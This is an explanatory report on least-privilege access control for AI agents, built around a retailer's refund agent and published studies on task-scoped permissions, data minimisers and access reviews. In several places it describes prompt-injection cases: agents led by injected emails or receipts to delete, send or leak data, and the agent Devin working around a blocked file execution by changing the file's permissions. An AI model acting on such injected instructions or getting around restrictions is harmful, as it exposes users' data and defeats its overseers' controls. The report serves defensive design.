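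The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners advise organisations to give each role only the access it needs, limited to the exact resources, operations and timeframes required. Organisations should widen an agent's access in stages as they learn how it behaves, rather than grant full access at launch and plan to cut it back. The agencies also advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. The refund agent reads payment records, so an organisation that follows this advice strictly might not deploy it.

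The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, suggests limiting an agent's tools and access to outside systems at the design stage. It distinguishes the range of actions an agent can take, which depends on its tools and permissions, from its autonomy, which is how freely it can decide how to reach a goal. The retailer can therefore let the refund agent plan its own lookups and still confine it to five tables.

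IMDA also describes agents that operate a computer and browser as a person would, without specially defined tools. A list of permitted database tables would do little to limit such an agent. If it worked in a logged-in employee's browser, it could open any page the employee could, so the retailer would have to give the agent its own account and restrict that account's access.

None of these documents measures whether organisations that follow the guidance have fewer leaks. The case for setting access by role is based mainly on how databases enforce limits and on long experience with employees and ordinary software.

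### Keeping development credentials out of production

A good access policy has no effect if the agent is deployed with the wrong credential. *Back to the Future*, a post by two NIST identity specialists, notes that people often leave agents' keys unprotected in configuration files. A team that copies those files to the production server also copies the keys.

The usual remedy is to use separate credentials for development and production. The development credential opens only a test database filled with invented customers. It can cover all 40 tables because they contain no real customer data, so the developer doesn't have to wait for the administrator each time the agent needs another table. The administrator creates the production credential from the approved policy. The deployment system, which installs new versions of the agent, supplies that credential at launch, so the developer never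 needs to see it.

Before launch, the team runs its final tests with a credential that has the production limits but connects to the test database. If the policy omits a table the agent needs, the agent fails during testing instead of in front of a customer. The invented data in that database has to include a disputed payment, or the tests won't cover that case.

A release check can then enforce the separation. Whenever someone tries to deploy the agent, the deployment system would:

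1. Find every credential in the agent's settings and tools, and look each one up in a register of approved credentials.
2. Stop the release if any credential is missing from the register or marked as a development credential.
3. Ask the database what the agent's credential can read, and stop if this goes beyond the policy.
4. Try to read a table the policy forbids, such as addresses, and stop if the attempt succeeds.
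5. Confirm that the owner still works for the company and that the policy hasn't expired.

With the refund agent's original credential, the release would stop at step two. If someone had wrongly registered that credential for production, step three would find that it gave access to 35 tables too many. Step four uses tests that expect a refusal, which fail if the access is too broad. Ordinary tests miss this problem because they check only that permitted actions work.

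The closest official recommendation is from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners, who call for a trusted registry that ties each agent's identity to its authorised role. Systems should deny access to any agent or key that isn't in the registry. This protects the retailer even when someone skips the release check for an urgent fix, because the production database would reject the development credential.

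The check covers only the credentials it can find. If the refund agent's email tool logged in to the support mailbox with a password stored on another server, the check could miss it and the release would go through. The team would have to register the tools' credentials as carefully as the agent's own.

If an agent is already running on a development credential, the team can create a new credential from the policy and switch the agent to it, rather than trimming the old one table by table. The team can keep the old credential stored securely for a short time in case something breaks, but then has to cancel it. Otherwise, anyone who finds it can still use it to access all 40 tables.

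### Vague mandates

An access policy can only be as precise as the mandate it is based on. If the retailer had written that the agent "helps customers with refunds and related matters", a developer could justify access to addresses because deliveries are related to refunds, and access to old support messages because complaints are too. People also have a reason to write broad mandates, since these save them from having to ask for approval again.

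Experience with HIPAA gives this objection some weight. In 2016, the National Committee on Vital and Health Statistics, which advises HHS, recommended that the department update its guidance on the minimum necessary rule. The guidance dated from 2002 and was revised in 2003. In it, HHS acknowledges that it can't anticipate every question, and leaves each organisation to write policies that suit its own business. A hospital can comply by stating that everyone involved in treatment may need the whole record, so the rule ensures that a justification exists but doesn't ensure that anyone thought it through.

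The derivation does make vagueness easier to spot. Nobody can list the decisions involved in "related matters", so the work stops at the second step, before anyone has granted access to any table. The retailer could also ask two people to derive the tables separately from the same mandate. If one lists five tables and the other lists 12, the mandate needs rewriting. This check would take perhaps an afternoon, and the retailer would find a vague mandate much earlier than if it waited for an incident.

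Even an argument about the mandate is useful. The National Committee on Vital and Health Statistics saw it as a benefit of the HIPAA rule that it prompts people to discuss what information they need and why. The refund agent's developer and the database administrator never had that discussion.

A mandate that is precise when written can be wrong six months later. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners describe a purchasing agent with broad access whose permissions the organisation evaluated only at initial deployment. Other agents come to rely on it, and an attacker who takes over a minor tool in its workflow can alter contracts and approve payments. A role-based policy would have given the agent less access at the start, but someone would still have needed to notice when its job changed.

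### One role, many tasks

A role has to cover everything the agent might do in the job, so it allows more access than any single task needs. If only 2 of the 10,000 claims the refund agent decides each year require the disputed payments table, the agent can still read that table during the other 9,998, and a malicious return form could exploit that access on any of them.

Row limits close part of this gap, because a rule written in advance can limit the agent to the rows of whichever customer files the next claim. But the disputed payments table has no customer numbers, so such a rule wouldn't work there.

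The retailer could also split the role between two agents. The main agent would have access to four tables and would pass any claim with a disputed payment to a second agent with access to all five. IMDA notes that using several specialised agents allows each one's tools and permissions to be set separately. An ordinary return form would then never reach an agent that can read the disputes. An attacker could dispute a payment to reach the second agent, but that takes more effort and leaves a record at the bank.

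Splitting agents also has drawbacks. If the retailer had 12 agents and split each into four narrower ones, it would have 48 policies to maintain. With yearly expiry, somebody would have to renew almost one a week and would be unlikely to read each one closely. The narrower agents would also have to share information, and Microsoft warns that several reasonable roles can combine to allow something nobody approved. Splitting off the two disputed claims a year is probably worthwhile because the table exposes so many people. Splitting the agent further, so that one part reads orders and another reads returns, would gain very little.

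Role limits can be useful even if they aren't narrow enough alone. Del Rosario and colleagues recommend giving an agent only the tools for its current step, but point out that this doesn't settle what the agent should ever be allowed to do. A role limit sets that maximum. For example, a role that excludes customers' addresses would still block access to them if the software that grants access for each task made a mistake, or if an attacker tricked it into treating an address as necessary for a refund. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners also want both role limits and narrower checks. They say fixed role checks often miss the context of an agent's decisions, and they recommend checking authorisation again at each request. These further checks add more protection when a typical task needs much less access than the role allows, a gap researchers have begun to measure.

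## Working out access for each task

A refund clerk keeps the same access all day because changing it for every claim would take longer than deciding the claim. Someone would have to read the claim, work out which records the clerk needed, change the clerk's account and change it back afterwards. So organisations give people access by role, even though most of that access goes unused on any one claim.

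Supporters of task-scoped access think agents make this compromise unnecessary. An agent's task arrives as text, so a program can read it, choose the permissions and issue a credential that expires when the task ends. Noyan, in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, argues that an agent can't misuse a credential it doesn't have, however well it reasons or evades oversight. A monitor, by contrast, would have to recognise every new trick. The argument holds only if the agent can't get the credential some other way, such as by finding a password in a settings file.

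For the refund agent, task-scoped access would help most with the disputed payments table. The agent could then read that table only when handling a claim that involves a dispute, and there are about two of those a year.

### Predicting permissions from the task description

Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tested a system that grants a permission only if three checks allow it. Each department has a role ceiling that limits its permissions. A classifier, a small language model trained only for this job, reads the task description and predicts which permissions the task needs. Fixed rules then forbid risky combinations. One rule removes the permission to make web requests from any task that can also read the database, except in the data department, whose analysts need both for their reports.

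The test used 600 task descriptions for an invented company with six departments. Each came with a list of the permissions the task needed, chosen from a set of 15 that included reading the database and emailing outsiders. Noyan gave the riskiest permissions a weight of 3, the middle group 2 and the safest 1, so an agent with all 15 had a total weight of 31. The classifier was trained on 500 of the tasks. On the other 100, Noyan compared each method with giving every task all 15 permissions.

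| Method | Weighted access removed | Tasks that lost a permission they needed |
|---|---|---|
| Role ceiling alone | 27.9% | 2% |
| Classifier alone | 84.2% | 21% |
| Ceiling and classifier | 84.4% | 23% |
| Ceiling, classifier and forbidden combinations | 84.4% | 23% |

The measure in the middle column also counts permissions that the task needed, so a system that granted nothing would score 100%. But the full system left little excess access. The average task kept permissions with a weight of 4.85, of which only about 0.53 was unnecessary. The starting point of all 15 permissions also inflates the 84.4%, because it is broader than any department's role ceiling. Compared with the role ceiling alone, a fairer test, the classifier removed 78.3% of the access that the ceiling had left.

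Before running the experiments, Noyan set two requirements for using the system to block permissions in a real company. Fewer than 10% of tasks could lose a permission they needed, and average precision, the share of granted permissions that were necessary, had to reach 0.90. The trained classifier met the precision requirement but was far from meeting the other, and no setting met both. Claude Haiku 4.5, a general-purpose model that Noyan gave only six examples, came closer on lost permissions, with 11% of tasks losing one they needed. But it gave 42% of tasks at least one permission they didn't need, compared with 23% for the classifier.

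A stronger model might do better, but Noyan blames much of the remaining error on the list of permissions. "Read the database" alone made up 34% of the weighted excess that the classifier left. That single permission covers both the product list and everyone's salary, so no classifier can grant access to one without the other. With this list, even a perfect classifier would give the refund agent access to all 40 tables, which is worse than the role policy. The retailer would need a separate permission for each table before predicting which ones a task needs.

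The rules against combining certain permissions made no difference to the results because the classifier never granted a forbidden combination. Noyan then removed the classifier and applied the rules to the role ceilings. This cut the weighted access of three departments by 11.5% to 13.6%, but blocked between 6% and 31% of their legitimate tasks. Of the 57 blocked tasks, 56 needed only one permission from a forbidden pair and lost it because the department's ceiling also contained the other. Noyan therefore recommends enforcing such rules during the task, by refusing the second permission only once the agent has used the first.

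All 600 descriptions were synthetic and described honest work. Refund claims are much more alike than the work of six departments, so a classifier for the refund agent would probably make fewer mistakes. Even so, if it withheld a permission the agent needed on 21% of its 10,000 claims a year, 2,100 claims, or about six a day, would fail or have to wait for a person.

### Deriving permissions from a plan or a request

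A system can also work out access from a plan the agent submits. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) has the agent list its calls in the plan, then computes the narrowest permissions that cover them. It works with OAuth, the standard that lets a user give an app access to an account, such as Gmail, without sharing the password. Each service divides access into scopes, and each scope allows a set of calls.

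The narrowest scope for each call doesn't always give the narrowest access overall, because several scopes may allow the same call. In Google Calendar, this is true of 24 of the 37 calls. Suppose the retailer offered three scopes:

- "Orders" allows two calls, which look up an order and list a customer's orders.
- "Returns" allows two calls, which look up a return and list a customer's returns.
- "Claims" allows three calls, which look up an order, a return and the refund policy.

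A plan that looks up one order and one return could use the scopes "orders" and "returns", which together allow four calls, or the scope "claims", which allows three. MiniScope weights each scope by the number of calls it allows, then finds the set with the lowest total weight that covers every call in the plan. Here it would choose "claims". Other weightings could give other answers, and *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that the MiniScope study doesn't discuss whether there is always a single best set.

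The agent starts with no permissions. If its plan needs more than the user has granted, MiniScope asks the user, who can allow a scope once, for the session or permanently. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, a user asks the agent to reply to an email about an event. The email contains an instruction to delete it after replying, so the agent adds a deletion to its plan. MiniScope then asks the user for permission to send and delete messages, and the user can refuse. This works only if the user notices that the request didn't involve deleting anything, and people who approve 93% of prompts may miss that.

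In tests on invented requests to ten real applications, MiniScope added 1% to 6% to the running time. Commercial language models asked to choose the smallest set of permissions directly succeeded in only 70% to 83% of cases. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, MiniScope needed the user's confirmation 18% to 60% of the time, depending on the kind of user.

MiniScope doesn't stop an agent from misusing a scope it already has. An agent with permission to look up orders could look up anyone's, because the scope covers the type of call and not the order number. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes PAuth, a system meant to prevent this by also checking the details of each call. The user signs the text of the task so that the agent can't alter it, and each service works out which calls the task implies.

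Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a quarter of a Citi credit card balance from a Chase bank account. A language model run by Chase translates the task into a short program in a restricted form of Python. Ordinary software then extracts the calls that Chase should expect, in this case one transfer to the credit card for the balance divided by four. Citi digitally signs the balance it reports, so the agent can't change the figure on the way to Chase. If the balance is $400, Chase accepts a payment of $100, but asks the user first if the agent tries to pay $101 or to pay someone else.

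In one test task, the user asks the agent to return 10.00 that a friend has just sent. The bank looks for the matching transaction and expects a payment of exactly 10.00 to the sender, so injected text can't redirect the money.

A similar check would help the retailer. Its refund tool pays only the original card and at most 200 euros, but a misled agent could still refund 200 euros for a 30-euro kettle. A rule that took the amount from the order would prevent this. Partial refunds would be harder to check because the amount depends on the agent's judgement of the damage. PAuth treats a value that depends on a model's judgement as unpredictable, so a person would have to approve the payment.

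Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 tasks with fully specified descriptions. It allowed all of them without prompting the user, and it caught all 634 calls that departed from the task, for example by changing a recipient. When the researchers used the original descriptions, some of which were vague or referred to other files, only 71 tasks went through without a prompt. PAuth relies on the user to write an unambiguous task and read it carefully before signing. It also shows the task to every service involved, because each service needs the task to check calls against it.

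### Filtering the records

An agent with the right permissions can still read more than it needs, because a single lookup may return a customer's whole record. A data minimiser is software that reads the record first and passes the agent only the parts relevant to the task.

*AirGapAgent* (Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) tested a minimiser on a personal assistant that answers outsiders' questions, for example when it books a restaurant table. The minimiser is a language model that sees the task and all the user's data, and selects the relevant fields. A second model talks to the outsider and sees only those fields. The outsider can't influence the selection because it happens before the conversation starts. If the outsider later has a good reason to ask for something else, the assistant has to check with the user.

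The researchers invented 20 users, with 26 pieces of information each, and eight tasks. In the attacks, the outsider made up a reason for the assistant to share more, such as a claim that aliens would attack the Earth unless it revealed the user's age. An ordinary assistant running on Google's Gemini Ultra model protected 45% of the information it should have kept private, while the assistant with a minimiser protected 97%. The minimiser also held back some useful information, and the share of appropriate questions answered correctly fell from 98% to 87%.

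Newer models would probably be tricked by the alien scenario less often, but if a model never receives the user's age, protecting it doesn't depend on the model refusing to reveal it. Removed information can still leak indirectly, as when an email address contains the user's name. The minimiser also needs a clear description of the task. When Bagdasarian and colleagues gave it only a general area such as healthcare, average protection fell from 96.8% to 68.6%, even without an attack.

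*LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) combines a minimiser with agents that last for only one task. In its design, called AgentSandbox, a permanent agent keeps the user's profile and has no direct contact with outside services. For each task, the minimiser passes the necessary data to a new agent, which does the work and then shuts down. Its context disappears with it, so an injected instruction can't stay there and affect the next task. The main drawback of wiping an agent's context is losing what the agent has learned, but in this design the permanent agent keeps what it has learned between tasks.

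With GPT-4o, attacks on AgentSandbox succeeded 4.34% of the time on average across four kinds of work, compared with 27% to 74% for an agent without defences. Without an attack, AgentSandbox completed 82.00% of tasks and the undefended agent 83.81%. AgentSandbox also checks incoming and outgoing messages, so the minimiser accounts for only part of the reduction in successful attacks. The researchers used one type of injected message and assumed that the user's own request was honest.

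The refund agent can get much of this benefit without a second language model. When a customer claims that a kettle arrived broken, the retailer's code can create a credential for that claim alone, with the customer and order numbers already filled in. It can cancel the credential as soon as the agent decides the claim.

| Data | Access set by role | Access for the kettle claim |
|---|---|---|
| Orders | All of this customer's orders | The kettle order |
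| Returns | All of this customer's returns | The kettle's return |
| Refund policy | All of it | All of it |
| Payment status | All of this customer's payments | The payment for the kettle |
| Disputed payments | Every customer's disputes | None, unless this payment is disputed |

The last row makes by far the biggest difference. Row limits in the role policy already keep the agent to one customer's orders, returns and payments, so narrowing these to a single order protects little more. It could also stop the agent from finding the right order if the customer typed the wrong number. The retailer might reasonably let the agent see all the customer's orders and tighten only its access to disputes.

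The retailer can't tell from the claim alone whether the agent will need the disputes, but it can find out during the task. If the payment record shows a dispute, the retailer's code can open a lookup for that one case. A separate program would search the bank's table and give the agent only the outcome, so the agent would never see other customers' names. The customer's message doesn't affect whether the lookup opens, because that depends on the payment record.

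### How long access lasts

An agent also has excess access when it gets a permission too early or keeps it too long. *CreepScope* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures this in capability-steps. Each capability-step is one permission that the agent has at one step but doesn't need for that step.

In their example, an agent reads a file, changes a configuration and sends a message. Each step needs one permission. The table shows how many unnecessary permissions the agent has at each step.

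| How the agent gets permissions | Read | Configure | Send | Total excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at the start, kept to the end | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Each when first needed, kept to the end | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Each when needed, removed after the step | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Of the six capability-steps in the top row, three come from permissions the agent hasn't needed yet and three from permissions it has finished with. Granting each permission when the agent first needs it removes only the first three. If a task has *n* steps and each needs a different permission, the excess is *n*(*n* − 1) capability-steps when the agent holds every permission throughout, or 90 for a ten-step task. The excess is half that when each permission is granted at first need, and 0 when each is also removed after its step.

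Yu and colleagues then replayed 12 invented workflows of four to seven steps. An agent with every permission in its area of work had an average excess of 117.33 capability-steps, a figure that depends on how many permissions the researchers chose to include. The average was 26 for an agent that got all the task's permissions at the start, 13 for one that got them as needed and kept them, and 0 for one that lost them after each step. The formula gives the same 26 and 13 if the workflows are spread evenly over those lengths, so the replay confirms that the counting works, but it can't show how much excess access real agents have.

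The zero relies on an oracle, meaning the software already had a correct list of what each step needed. A real system would have to predict those needs, and each wrong prediction would either leave excess access or block the work.

The researchers also ran a small language model, Qwen2 7B, on one simulated email task. After the agent had sent an approved message, a delivery receipt arrived with an injected instruction to send another message to an outsider. The model tried to send it in all 12 runs. The second message went out in all nine runs where the agent still had permission to send, and in none of the three where it had lost permission. Removing access after use stopped the attack because the instruction arrived after the approved message had been sent. If it had arrived earlier, the agent would still have had permission to send.

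Removing read access can't undo what the agent has already read, and it matters little for a refund agent that can read only a single order. Restricting when the agent can use the refund tool is more useful. The agent should get access to the tool only after it has checked the order and payment, and should lose that access after one refund.

### Leases and a budget

Removing permissions after every step is hard when nobody knows the steps in advance. A coding assistant asked to fix a failing build may have to read the code to determine whether it needs to change anything. For agents like this, Parkinson and colleagues propose a looser arrangement called elastic least privilege.

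The agent always has a small set of permissions, its baseline. The owner also sets a wider envelope, which limits what the agent can request without a policy change. The agent gets extra permissions on leases that expire automatically, after at most 60 minutes for reading and 20 for writing in the researchers' example. If the agent keeps needing the same permission, the owner can consider adding it to the baseline.

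Each extra permission also uses up a budget for as long as the agent holds it. The rate depends on what the permission allows, how often the agent has recently asked for more permissions, and how close the session is to a forbidden combination. One such combination is untrusted text, private data and a way to send data out or change things. The budget refills slowly, and if it runs out, the agent loses all its extra permissions.

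In the build example, reading has a weight of 1 and writing a weight of 3. The assistant has already read public comments, which count as untrusted text, so it has one of the three parts of the forbidden combination. This multiplies the weights by 1.5, so reading the code uses 1.5 units a minute. Writing to the public repository would add a second part and raise the multiplier to 3. Reading and writing together would use 3 × (1 + 3), or 12 units a minute.

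An assistant that took both permissions for 20 minutes would use 240 units, or 12 a minute. A more careful one could use 9 units to read for six minutes, then get write access for another six. Because this is a second request, the rate would be slightly higher, at about 14 units a minute, which adds 84 units. If the assistant gave up both permissions as soon as it finished, it would use 93 units in total and have write access for only six minutes.

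These figures come from a simulation whose settings Parkinson and colleagues chose to illustrate the idea. Nobody has yet shown that agents would use the costs this way. Agents might ignore the costs, or save units by doing the job badly.

Charging for access was first proposed for human users. A 2004 report suggested giving US intelligence staff tokens to spend on opening documents, with riskier access costing more. One worry about later designs was that people would have to think about costs every time they opened something. An agent can compare costs on every call without tiring. But people had a reason to save their budgets, since spending too fast could lead to an audit. The threat of an audit doesn't deter an agent, so the system has to enforce the spending limit.

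In another simulated example, an injected instruction tells the coding assistant to collect its user's private code and publish it. The assistant requests access to one private repository a minute. Each request uses more of its access budget than the last, and after eight repositories too little remains for a ninth. The owner then gets one combined request for 22 private repositories while the assistant is supposed to be summarising public comments, which is much easier to recognise as suspicious than 22 separate prompts. About ten minutes later the budget runs out, and the assistant loses access to the eight repositories it had opened.

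A ceiling on combinations stops the leak by preventing any session that has read private code from writing to a public repository, even after the assistant loses access to that code. The budget only limits how much private code the assistant can read. An agent could disclose something serious within seconds while using little of its budget, so Parkinson and colleagues recommend forbidding irreversible actions or requiring approval for each one.

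The refund agent probably doesn't need a budget. The claims it handles are short and similar, and the retailer's code can open the right records directly. A budget makes more sense for general-purpose agents, whose owners can't list the steps of each task but can decide how much access is too much.

### When the task description can't be trusted

Someone who can change a task's description may be able to widen the agent's access. Noyan acknowledges that the classifier would grant too much access if an attacker manipulated the description, and tested it only on honest descriptions. Surapani and colleagues raise the same problem with PAuth, where a manipulated prompt may ask for more than the user intended. The refund agent is especially exposed because strangers write the claims it handles. A customer could falsely mention a bank dispute, and a classifier reading the claim might give the agent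 access to the disputed payments table.

One defence is to set the agent's access before it reads anything untrusted. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes a system for coding agents that predicts what a task will need and uses the prediction to limit access for the whole task. The system sets this limit before it sees any text from the code repository or output from tools, so an instruction hidden in either can't affect the limit. AirGapAgent's minimiser also relies on setting access first.

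A refund claim starts with untrusted text, so the retailer can't choose the agent's access before that text arrives, but it can keep the customer's message away from the software that chooses the access. That software needs only the claim, customer and order numbers, and the payment record shows whether there is a dispute. The retailer should also check that the order belongs to the logged-in customer, or someone could get access to another person's order by typing its number.

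Some tasks have no such fixed form, so the software has to read free text to work out what the agent needs. The role ceiling is then the main protection. If the system grants only permissions that the task description calls for and the ceiling allows, a manipulated description can at worst give the agent everything in its role.

A role ceiling offers little protection if the role is broad. In Noyan's test, the department ceilings removed only 27.9% of the weighted access, so an attacker who completely fooled the classifier could give the agent the other 72.1%. The refund agent's ceiling is much narrower, at five of 40 tables. But if the role policy lets the agent search the disputed payments table directly, a successful attack could still expose the name of everyone in it. The retailer can prevent this by putting the separate lookup program in the role policy too, so the agent can never search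 the table itself.

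## Removing access by recorded use and regular review

Setting access by role or task requires someone to predict what the agent will need. Netflix avoided most of that work for its ordinary software. In Farrow's *Interview with Travis McPeak* (2018), McPeak, an engineer on Netflix's cloud security team, says the company gave each new application a default set of mostly harmless permissions, recorded which ones it used, and automatically removed the rest after a set time. Dangerous permissions still needed manual review. A developer could get a removed permission back after a short conversation, because the system would remove it again if the application didn't use it.

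McPeak argues that nobody is well placed to list in advance the permissions an application needs. Developers know what their application does but often not which permissions it needs, and the security team, which knows the permissions, can't tell when an application has changed and no longer needs some of them. In Security Boulevard's *Least Privilege, Automated and Gift Wrapped for You* (2021), McPeak counted 9,286 permissions across 258 services at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. Administrators with this many permissions to choose from tend to grant too many. Google Cloud gives the example of an administrator who doesn't understand a colleague's needs and gives her the Editor role, which has more than 2,000 permissions.

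Recorded use is also convenient for agents already running. If the refund agent has used its development credential for months, the retailer can look up which tables it queried. But a log is weaker evidence of what an agent needs than of what a program needs, because an agent composes its own queries and the log includes those that turned out to be useless.

### An audit, step by step

An owner could audit an agent's access as follows.

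1. List every agent, its owner, and every credential it uses. Find an owner for any agent that lacks one before going further.
2. Work out each agent's reachable access, including what its tools' credentials open.
3. Match each permission to the logs, and note when the agent last used it.
4. Rank the unused permissions by how much harm they could do.
5. Disable them in that order, without deleting anything yet.
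6. Watch for failures, including claims that the agent now decides wrongly.
7. Delete the disabled permissions once enough time has passed for rare tasks to come up.
8. Keep a copy of the old policy throughout, so that someone can restore a permission within minutes.

The second step is the hardest. Parkinson and colleagues point out that the system issuing an agent's credentials can count only the access it has issued. They treat the rest, such as tokens that tools keep for themselves, as an open research problem. Access can also pass through a chain of accounts. Google Cloud's *Overview of role recommendations* describes program accounts that are allowed to act as other program accounts, which may in turn act as others. For the refund agent, the audit has to include the support mailbox that its email tool can open. The mail system's log, not the database's, records what the tool read there.

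The third step depends on logs that may not exist. McPeak warned that AWS left many actions unlogged, so a policy built from its logs could omit vital permissions. Kern (2026), in a dissertation on maintaining access policies, adds that logs can be ambiguous and that the law may restrict their use because employers can also use them to monitor staff.

An ordinary program that loses a permission it needs in the sixth step will usually stop with an error, but an agent may look for another way. *The Read-Only Ratchet*, a post on the personal blog tianpan.co, recounts a 2025 incident in which the coding agent Devin, misled by an injected instruction, couldn't run a file it had downloaded. It opened a second terminal, changed the file's permissions and ran it. If the refund agent couldn't read the disputed payments table, it might approve the claim anyway, and the customer would be paid twice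 without any error appearing.

### The cloud providers' tools

AWS, Google and Netflix have each built software that compares permissions with recorded use. AWS's IAM (identity and access management) Access Analyzer finds roles, keys, passwords and permissions that have gone unused for a set period, which is 90 days by default. A version included in AWS's Security Hub has a fixed 90-day period and rechecks its findings every 24 hours. In 2024, AWS added recommendations, so the tool now drafts a narrower policy for the owner and links to the pages for deleting unused roles and keys (AWS, 2024).

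Google's IAM recommender also tries to predict which permissions an account will need beyond those its log shows it using. If many accounts use permissions A, B and C together, and an account with all three has used only A and B, the recommender may suggest keeping C. It changes nothing without the owner's approval. It never recommends removing a permission that an account has used in the last 90 days, but Google says it can't guarantee that its recommendations won't cut off access somebody needs.

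Netflix's tool, *Repokid*, goes further and removes the access itself. According to its documentation, an owner can exempt a role that does something important only occasionally, and the software stores old versions of each policy so that the owner can restore one. It can also find every role with a particular dangerous permission and remove only that permission.

| | AWS IAM Access Analyzer | Google's IAM recommender | Netflix's Repokid |
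|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 90 days by default | At most 90 days; the owner can accept 30 or 60 for some roles | Skips roles less than 90 days old by default |
| Who removes access | The owner | The owner | The software; scheduled removals wait seven days by default |
| Provision for rare needs | The owner can choose a longer period | The software predicts some of them | The owner can exempt a role |

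All three tools check cloud permissions, which may be too broad to help the retailer. InfoQ (2023) reported that AWS's tool could detect unused access to any service, but could identify unused individual actions for only 200 services. If the refund agent reaches all 40 tables through a single permission to connect to the database, the tool will record that permission as used and recommend no change. The retailer would need the database's own query log to see which tables the agent uses.

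The best published results come from AWS researchers D'Antoni, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Reducing Privilege for Access Control Policies*. They collected three months of logs for 11 real roles that colleagues had volunteered. Their software tries small edits to a role's existing policy, such as replacing "every action that begins with Get" with one action, or a whole storage area with one folder. It then selects the least permissive version that still allows every request in the log. Because it limits access by folder rather than by file, the role can still open files added to that folder later.

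On average, the software removed 76% of the actions a role could take. One role went from 726 actions to 20. To test whether this was too strict, the researchers built policies from the first part of each log and tried them on the whole log. Policies built from the first half allowed every request. When policies were built from only the first 10%, one role's policy allowed just 62% of requests, and others also blocked some requests. The roles that needed more of the log had started by creating resources and writing data, then moved on to other work.

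These are good results for software with a steady routine. But a permission that a role needs once a year might not appear in a three-month log, so the test couldn't detect that it had been wrongly removed. D'Antoni and colleagues also assume that the log contains no malicious requests, which is reasonable for an application that its developers try out privately before launch, but much less so for an agent that reads refund claims from strangers. If an injected instruction made the refund agent look up addresses, the log would record that as use, and the agent would keep its access to addresses.

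AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries* applies the method to agents. The agent starts with no permissions, and the owner adds only those each task requires, using logged activity as a guide. AWS combines this with a ceiling on permissions that still applies if someone later widens the agent's policy, credentials that last 15 to 60 minutes, and a quarterly check for unused access. It also warns against doing what the refund agent's developer did, which was to grant more access whenever the agent ran into an error, without asking whether the agent had a legitimate reason to make the request.

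A log of successful queries can show which permissions to remove but not which to add, because it has no record of tables the agent couldn't open. If an agent starts with no access, its owner has to use the agent's mandate, a trial with invented data, or its refused requests to decide what access to grant.

### The refund agent's 90-day log

Suppose the retailer audits the development credential over 90 days, during which the agent decides about 2,500 claims. The log shows queries to nine tables.

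| Table | Claims in which the agent queried it | Does the role need it? |
|---|---|---|
| Orders | 2,500 | Yes |
| Refund policy | 2,500 | Yes |
| Payment status | 2,420 | Yes |
| Returns | 2,150 | Yes |
| Addresses | 610 | No |
| Old support messages | 480 | No |
| Fraud scores | 190 | No |
| Loyalty points | 75 | No |
| Product reviews | 30 | No |
| Disputed payments | 0 | Yes |
| The other 30 tables | 0 | No |

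Keeping access only to tables the agent has used would leave it with nine tables and remove 31. Thirty of those removals would be correct, and the retailer could identify them in an afternoon. But the agent would keep five tables it only browsed, including addresses and fraud scores, and would lose access to the disputed payments table, which it needs.

Raising the threshold to keep only tables that the agent queried in at least 1,000 claims would remove its access to all five browsed tables. But no threshold could keep the disputed payments table without also keeping the other 30 unused tables, because they all have a count of zero. Google's predictions probably wouldn't help keep the disputed payments table either, since they depend on patterns shared by many accounts and no other company has this table.

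A longer log would help, but slowly. If disputed claims arrive at random at an average rate of two a year, there is a 61% chance that a given 90-day period contains none. The chance is 37% for 180 days and 14% for a year, and the retailer would need about 18 months of logs to bring it down to 5%. Repeating the 90-day check increases the risk, and a retailer that applied the rule every quarter would have about a 98% chance of removing the table within a year. A longer log would also include more tables that the agent had opened once for no good reason.

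The log is more useful if the retailer already has the role policy. The retailer can then remove access to the 30 tables that appear in neither the log nor the policy, keep access to disputed payments, and investigate the five browsed tables. The agent may be opening addresses in a quarter of claims because its instructions mention delivery problems. If so, the retailer should correct the instructions as well as remove the access.

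### How well people review access

Someone who understands refunds could spot both mistakes in the log-based rule, and organisations already rely on access reviews for this kind of judgement. Regulators in finance and healthcare require these reviews, but reviewers seem to remove very little access.

Ten specialists surveyed for *Digital Nudges for Access Reviews* (Baumer, Reittinger and colleagues, 2024) estimated, on average, that 22.8% of permissions in medium-sized and large organisations are excessive. The paper contrasts this with a real case from *Monitoring Access Reviews by Crowd Labelling* (Groll, Kern and colleagues, 2021), in which reviewers revoked only 1.2% of the permissions they checked. If the specialists' estimate held for that organisation, its reviewers found at most one in 19 of the excessive permissions. The estimate is an informed guess about organisations in general,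 but it would have to be far too high for the reviewers to have found most of them.

The specialists' accounts make the low figure easier to believe. A large organisation may ask hundreds of managers to check more than 100,000 permissions, many with names the managers don't understand. One specialist's organisation required reviewers to write a note about each permission, and one reviewer got past this by typing question marks into every box. Reviewers also face the incentives that stop owners from removing access.

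Baumer and colleagues then ran an experiment with 102 people from a university, mostly students of business computing and IT security. Each reviewed 160 permissions in a fictional marketing department, half of them excessive, using a document that explained what every team did. Participants took 22 minutes on average, or about eight seconds per permission. The study's averages imply that the average participant removed about 61 of the 80 excessive permissions and, by mistake, about nine of the 80 that employees needed. Of the permissions that remained, 21.6% were excessive.

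Only one participant approved everything, and one rejected everything. The six who finished within six minutes did noticeably worse than the rest, but across the whole group, taking longer wasn't associated with better decisions. The participants had all the information they needed and didn't risk annoying colleagues, so their results probably show what reviewers can do under good conditions, while the 1.2% case is a better guide to what happens in a busy office.

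Better review software may not improve accuracy much. *To authorize or not authorize* (2014), a study with 340 participants, compared a new review interface with two commercial ones. Participants using the new interface were more efficient in five of seven tasks, but more accurate in only one and less accurate in another.

Reviewers might do better if they could see how each permission came about. Kern proposes using change histories, which record who received which access and when. At a pharmaceutical technology company, this method flagged 1,157 cases in which someone had a role that didn't fit the usual pattern. The company's experts only had time to check some of them, and found likely excess access.

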